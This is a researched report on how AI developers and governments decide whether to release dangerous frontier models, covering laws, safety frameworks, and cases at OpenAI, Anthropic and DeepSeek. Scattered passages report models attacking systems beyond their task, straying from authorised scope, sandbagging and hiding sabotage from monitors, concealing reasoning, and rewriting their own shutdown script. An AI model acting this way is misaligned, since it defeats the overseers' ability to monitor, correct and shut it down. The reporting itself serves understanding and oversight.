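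Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

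Although Meta refused the Code, it must still meet every duty the Act places on its models and show the Commission by other means that it does. The Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright. Meta has much less freedom than the United States has over landmines, because it rejected only one way of complying with a law that already bound it.

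### Which rules can stop a release

The EU AI Act is the only one of these instruments that gives a regulator an explicit power over release. If a model poses a serious systemic risk or its developer breaks the rules, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require approval before release, so the Commission may well act only after a model is out, when a recall would do little to contain open weights.

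The American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers that use more than 10^26 operations in training to publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If one of these companies releases a model that its framework rules out, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

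New York's legislature approved a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York measures as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

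The American government has nevertheless used a law written for other purposes to stop a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Informal talks ended both restrictions within weeks. The paper cites legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Companies also cannot easily plan for such action, because there is no published threshold to test their models against.

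### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. They gave credit only for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent.

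Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50 percent. Weight security matters for restraint because a thief could publish the weights of a model that the developer had decided to withhold.

These scores probably understate what the companies do. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero, and it has some reason not to disclose its defences. Several signatories also build products mainly on other companies' models, so parts of the commitments fit them poorly. But governments accepted the commitments in place of rules, and outsiders can rely on them only if they can check whether companies keep them. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet each promise in a way others can verify.

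### Have companies kept the Seoul commitments?

The Seoul commitments gave companies until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 signatories. The eight signatories not on the list included Mistral, Samsung and all three Chinese companies.

Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports similar evidence from an index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI. The institute's expert panel found in December 2025 that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework. Z.ai had broken the promise it made when it signed at Seoul, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had never promised to publish one. The panel gave no company, including the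 American ones, a grade above C. It also credited the Chinese companies with stronger accountability in some areas, because Chinese law requires them to label AI-generated content and report incidents.

xAI met the deadline only in form. In February 2025 it published a draft that covered unspecified future models, and said it would produce a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, pointed out in May that xAI had missed its own deadline. The company published a full framework that August.

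A published framework may still contain very little. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. They scored between 8 and 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent. The criteria are demanding, and the grades measure what companies wrote down, not how they behaved. The gap between 35 and 52 percent is more useful than the scores themselves because it shows how much even the highest-scoring company could improve its framework by copying its rivals.

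It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing detailed safety information only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Companies that signed the Seoul text promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, but the text sets no deadline for publishing test results, so both sides could defend their reading.

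A similar dispute has arisen under California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow rules they wrote themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Vague wording protects companies under a law of this kind.

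Companies can also write one set of rules for the regulator and keep another for themselves. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its existing safety policy. He expects that a determined company could satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously. Anthropic's own policy was not necessarily weaker than its SB 53 framework, but a regulator could penalise the company only for breaking the framework.

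### The count of Chinese safety tests

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that Chinese companies had published safety results for only 3.6 percent of their models. In October 2026 news outlets in several languages carried a Reuters story about the figure, including in English (The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*) and French (Baptista, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*).

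SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of the models, but only nine models, or 1.1 percent of the total, had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 apparently came with statements too general to count.

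The method, which Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes in more detail, tends to produce a low percentage. SemiAnalysis gave credit only for a specific finding about a named model, for example on harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities. If a company tested its main model and then released five smaller versions, the result counted for one model out of six. The total also includes 116 research models and models released before any of the companies had made a safety commitment. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and count their versions differently.

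Companies may have run tests and kept the results private, so the count does not show that 96 percent of Chinese models went untested. It also does not show that Chinese companies are worse than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States. Nor does it measure breaches of the 2024 Chinese commitments, which do not require a published result for every model.

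It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model together with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users, and the government's latest safety framework describes dangerous capabilities but attaches no duties to them.

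### The calls for binding rules

Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency laws. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that these were no longer enough. He described political institutions as wise but very slow, and proposed giving a government agency the power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. OpenAI moved in the same direction in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

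On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay under the title "We Must Pace the Frontier". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles that he wants Congress to write into law for companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies must assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
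- Government agencies or approved outsiders must test and audit models, and the authorities can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to that of an employee.
- A company waits roughly 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models must meet safety and security standards that rise with their abilities, and the authorities can stop those that fall short.

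His main argument is that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its competitors. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even the six-week delay that Anthropic had imposed on its next training run was substantial.

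A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a memo arguing for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also said that companies should prove their safeguards before passing each new threshold. The memo was much less specific than the earlier text, although other outlets treated the two as a joint call for regulation. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that the memo did not mention government intervention or propose any way to enforce the limits.

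Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested for these thresholds, also has problems. It measures how well a model predicts text, so it is only an indirect guide to whether the model can build a weapon or break into a network. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

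### Would binding rules favour large firms?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has been the most prominent critic of these proposals. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if their models were so dangerous. He wrote that they were the ones setting the pace, and that they would face large product-liability claims if their models caused a damaging cyberattack (The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces the posts). This is a fair reply to a company that says it cannot act without a law, but it does not address the companies that would carry on. Google, Meta and xAI are close enough to the frontier that a pause by Anthropic and OpenAI might change which firm first releases a dangerous capability, without delaying the release by much.

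After Amodei's second essay, Sacks argued that binding rules would amount to "regulatory capture", in which an industry's largest firms shape regulation to keep out competitors. Risk reports and audits are fixed costs. Spending $10 million a year on them, for example, would take 2 percent of a company's revenue if it brought in $500 million, but only 0.02 percent if it brought in $50 billion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same case and adds that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business.

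Sacks also accused Anthropic's lobbyists of seeking a threshold of 10^25 operations. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion article, explains that leading models now take about 10^27, a hundred times as much, so a far higher threshold would still cover them. Sacks wrote that under the 10^25 threshold, a startup that adapted an open-weight model of that size would "presumably" have to meet every requirement.

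Anthropic's published proposal of June 2026 would not have this effect. It covers only developers that pass the 10^25 threshold and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so it would cover very few startups. Sacks was describing what he said lobbyists were asking for in private, so his objection depends on whether a bill keeps these financial tests. The European Commission's guidelines suggest another safeguard, under which a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

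Amodei's other positions are also hard to explain as a simple wish to protect Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says complying with federal rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A large firm mainly seeking its own advantage would probably ask for a single national standard and some immunity. Anthropic could still benefit if its rivals faced higher costs, and it has an obvious interest in where Congress draws the line.

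Exempting small firms is risky because they can release dangerous models too, especially as the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls. Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do. Such thresholds would target the danger better, but they would also cover some of the small firms that Sacks wants to protect. American rules would not bind a Chinese company that publishes its weights from China, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei accepts that competition with China limits how far the United States can slow down, but argues that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

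A law could also impose these costs without achieving much. Thezvi, who broadly supports Amodei's principles, doubts that risk reports and audits will have any force unless someone independent decides what they must contain and whether they are good enough. He says companies have given embedded evaluators somewhat less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for this work instead of relying on laws written for other industries.

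Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Trump opposed federal legislation, and in September House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made the principles in an earlier House AI report obsolete. The Business Times wrote that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections had improved the chances of a safety bill.

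## Holding back a model that stays on the developer's servers

American law does not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to withhold it, so developers mostly decide using their own frontier safety frameworks. A developer that offers only hosted access has more options than one that publishes weights. It can sell the model to everyone but block dangerous answers, reserve some functions for a few customers, or keep the whole model for its own staff.

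### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the company can measure it and it could plausibly lead to such harm. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

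Three capabilities currently meet these criteria, and each has two capability thresholds:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
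| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI's framework requires a model that reaches High capability to have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical capability needs them during development too, because someone inside the company could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model.

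Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two similar levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters such as the covid-19 pandemic. CB-1 is therefore close to OpenAI's High threshold for biology, and CB-2 is close to the first half of its Critical threshold.

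OpenAI tests a version of a model that almost never refuses a request, using the strongest settings and the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Automated tests come first, and experts can then investigate more closely, for example with laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this kind of full-strength testing among the practices that developers' frameworks share.

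If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI works out how someone could use it to cause severe harm and chooses safeguards against each route. OpenAI can argue that the model will refuse to help even when users try to trick it, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. Staged access relies on the last argument. A model that answers detailed questions about breaking into networks may be acceptable if only vetted security teams can ask them.

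### Who decides, and what they can choose

At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Only the board of directors can reverse these decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports.

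At Anthropic, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer make the equivalent decisions and report them to the board. Neither company's framework requires approval from a government or an independent tester.

The decision can go several ways, and the two companies used all of these options in 2026:

| Outcome | What it means | Case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General release with filters | Any customer can use the model, but filters block dangerous requests | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November |
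| Staged access | Vetted users get the model, or its most dangerous functions, before others do | Claude Mythos Preview, April; advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, September |
| Internal use only | Staff may test and use the model, but customers cannot | GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September |
| No further training | The developer stops making the model more capable | OpenAI's stop on training its most capable models, September |

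OpenAI's September stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The company went from suspecting this to releasing the model in 27 days.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights.

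This was less than the halt described in the framework but compatible with it, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and in August it was specifying them. But OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical models beforehand, so outsiders had nothing against which to judge the new controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already pointed out that this standard was missing, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

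The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and a significant amount of work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown mainly to Astra's test results and to one of several incidents that year in which AI agents exceeded their authority and broke into outside systems.

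OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

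In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try many times, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters and on monitoring that can spot misuse across several conversations.

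OpenAI began the release on 3 September. Ordinary customers would get Astra with its cyber safeguards on. A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI delayed Astra and set conditions on its use because of the Critical rating, but still released it.

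### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI did withhold the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model, planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later named it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

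The reported problem was the model's behaviour rather than its hacking ability. Good behaviour had been part of the case for releasing GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI tested models with its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack systems outside its assigned task in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. A successor that strayed from its instructions would have undermined that case even if it refused malicious users as reliably as Astra did.

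The replacement came about seven weeks after the report. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users and developers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. Astra was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for self-improvement. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

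Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI markets it for everyday work. Eleven weeks after the company first rated a model Critical, it was selling a cheap one to ordinary subscribers. The filters matter more now because many more people can try to get around them.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not make the model generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

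Later in the year Anthropic offered one model with two levels of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, for general customers, has the stricter safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for approved users, has fewer restrictions.

This lets Anthropic sell to the general market without giving every customer the dangerous functions. But it depends more on filters than Project Glasswing did. Most people had no access to Mythos Preview, so they had no filter to get past. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5.1, and a user who bypassed its safeguards could use some of them. OpenAI runs the same risk with Astra.

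### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, Scripps News reported. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

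Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to use the time to improve safety and security. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei considered that number representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, other developers may be storing dangerous models on systems with just as many flaws.

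Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The pause is a fairly costly promise. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, and its market value had since fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion. Amodei described the delays as costly. But Anthropic can end the pause at any time, and its shareholders will probably want it to.

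### Developers as their own examiners

OpenAI defined the Critical threshold, tested Astra against it, judged its own safeguards sufficient and then sold the model. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which campaigns for international AI governance, argues that nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI's Critical rating corresponds to any other developer's. It also credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount, including facts that go against the company's interest.

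The rating is probably more trustworthy than OpenAI's finding that its safeguards were adequate. The rating may have advertised Astra's power, but it also caused delays and extra costs. OpenAI had a much stronger interest in the safeguards finding, which allowed it to sell the model.

A framework also covers only the dangers its developer has listed. Thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, measurable threats. A danger that nobody has yet identified or knows how to measure would trigger no safeguards.

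Both companies have responded by letting in outside evaluators. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to an independent evaluation by METR. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

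Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give them access equal to an employee's. OpenAI instead gives each assessor the access it considers necessary for a particular evaluation. The possibility that assessors could embarrass the company with a critical report is a real constraint, but under the framework the chief executive and the board still decide whether to release a model.

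### An advantage for selected customers

Project Glasswing gave some of the world's richest companies a tool that most of their competitors could not buy. Two of the partners, Amazon and Google, also owned stakes in Anthropic. Small software firms outside the programme had to wait for access, even though they faced the same attackers.

The developers reply that a head start for defenders protects everyone. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, the fix reaches hundreds of millions of users, and Anthropic also gave this head start to organisations that maintain free software. OpenAI likewise argued that capable models should help defenders find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

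The benefit depends on how long the head start lasts. American rivals may catch up within a few months, and Mathur reports that Amodei puts Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind. The selected companies therefore have a few months to find and repair flaws, and everyone else has to install the repairs in the same period. A large company with its own security department can install them much more easily than a hospital or a small town.

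Admitting more defenders would be fairer, but it would also make vetting harder. A single dishonest customer, or a thief with an honest customer's password, could misuse the functions the developer has withheld from the public. OpenAI's plan to start with a few testers and then widen access is a reasonable compromise, but if the programme stays small, the first customers keep their advantage and most defenders gain nothing directly.

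### Risks inside the company

A model can do harm without reaching a customer. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with versions that lack the public model's safeguards. A malicious employee, or an outsider who broke in, could misuse such a version. Developers also use their models to write code for the next generation, so a model that worked against its developer could sabotage the research.

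OpenAI's main reply is that it now controls internal use more strictly. It trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On that timetable, an agent could keep going for up to an hour after detection, unless an automatic control stopped it sooner.

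The monitors also depend partly on reading the model's written reasoning, which has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests where it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

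Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' most advanced internal models can be released safely, according to an Axios report relayed by Business Standard. Unnamed sources described models that concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations. Some researchers questioned whether training should continue before better safety methods exist. If they are right, Anthropic's delays to training and internal deployment matter more than its pause on general release, because the company can still use the models itself during that pause.

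## Deciding whether a dangerous model may be downloaded

OpenAI and Anthropic can tighten access to a model after release. A developer that publishes weights has to decide on its restrictions before release and take into account how other people could modify the model.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek issued its first public rules for deciding whether a dangerous model may be downloaded. It had by then been publishing the weights of its main models for years, and its documentation describes the company as "adhering to an open-source approach".

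### What a developer gives up

A hosted model usually has two layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and separate filters on the developer's servers check questions and answers. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters.

A test of one of DeepSeek's models suggests how much the second layer can matter. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The filters therefore prevented about 70 percent of these attempts on DeepSeek's own service, but they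 would prevent none if the model ran on someone else's computer.

A smaller audit supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Moonshot's own filtered service and on another company's servers without the filter. The results differed materially, but the model also reasoned step by step only on Moonshot's service, so the filter may explain just part of the difference.

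A downloaded model still has the refusals trained into its weights, but people can remove them. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel points out that other people have since posted hundreds of versions without its refusals.

Users can also make a model more capable. *The “Bubble” of Risk* (Wei, 2025) reports that about $36 of computing raised an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent. A developer that tests only the version it is about to publish will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

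Finally, the developer cannot recall the weights, as Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, notes in an article on terrorist use of AI.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards even before users modify them. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not block requests to develop attack code or carry out offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights four days later, Forkast reports.

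### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. The company approves hosted access and open weights separately, so it can approve a model for only one of them. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) stresses that DeepSeek has not announced the closure of any particular model.

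In each of the four areas, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with a set of leading models that other companies offer only as hosted services. This comparison determines the model's level in each area, regardless of its general ranking, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be unusually good in one area, such as hacking. The table combines the conditions in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* with those that ChinaTechNews describes.

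| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for hosted access | Conditions for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval | The same, plus tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
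| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis | No release unless the analysis shows a documented margin of safety and the ethics committee approves |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek draws on red-line categories from a framework published by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The analysis compares the estimated risk remaining after safeguards with the red line, and the gap between them is the margin of safety. At L3, there must be a margin of safety, and DeepSeek must have recorded it internally.

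If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with that release. It can pause, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the second evaluation matters because a model that can deceive people may not be inclined to. 刘 adds that DeepSeek tests every model it proposes to publish in all four areas without the service filters. L1 models therefore go through these tests too, even though the policy lists the tests as a special condition only at L2.

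The AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee supervises the policy, and weights at L2 or L3 may be published only with its approval. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it considers this necessary. DeepSeek also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases.

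### An invented model at each level

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model called M and obtains the scores below. The two reference scores for cyberattacks are real, and all the other numbers are made up. The real scores come from a simulated attack on a company network that the British and American institutes ran in July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

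| Risk area | M | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed models | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (average step reached) | 20 | 17 | 28.5 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological (score out of 100) | 41 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
| Manipulation (score out of 100) | 30 | 35 | 52 | L1 |
| Loss of control (score out of 100) | 22 | 25 | 40 | L1 |

M trails the best open model in three of four areas, but its L2 rating for cyberattacks triggers the stricter conditions. In DeepSeek's tests, M carries out 3 of 100 malicious requests with its filters on and 45 with them off. The company might reasonably approve M for its website based on the first result but refuse to publish the weights because of the second.

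DeepSeek could then offer M only as a hosted service, give the weights to a few outside testers first, or retrain M with less material on hacking. If the retrained version reaches only step 16, it falls to L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after the ordinary assessment.

A successor that reaches step 30 would be at L3. Its weights would stay private unless DeepSeek could show that the remaining risk was comfortably below the red line. If the line were, for example, the ability to break into a well-defended power grid without human help, the company might argue that the model still fails to break into much easier networks. Experts inside DeepSeek would have to judge whether that margin was large enough.

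### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek

According to a source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, DeepSeek tested its models for these dangers in 2025. It did not announce the results. The new policy improves on this practice by requiring the documentation for each release to state the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing.

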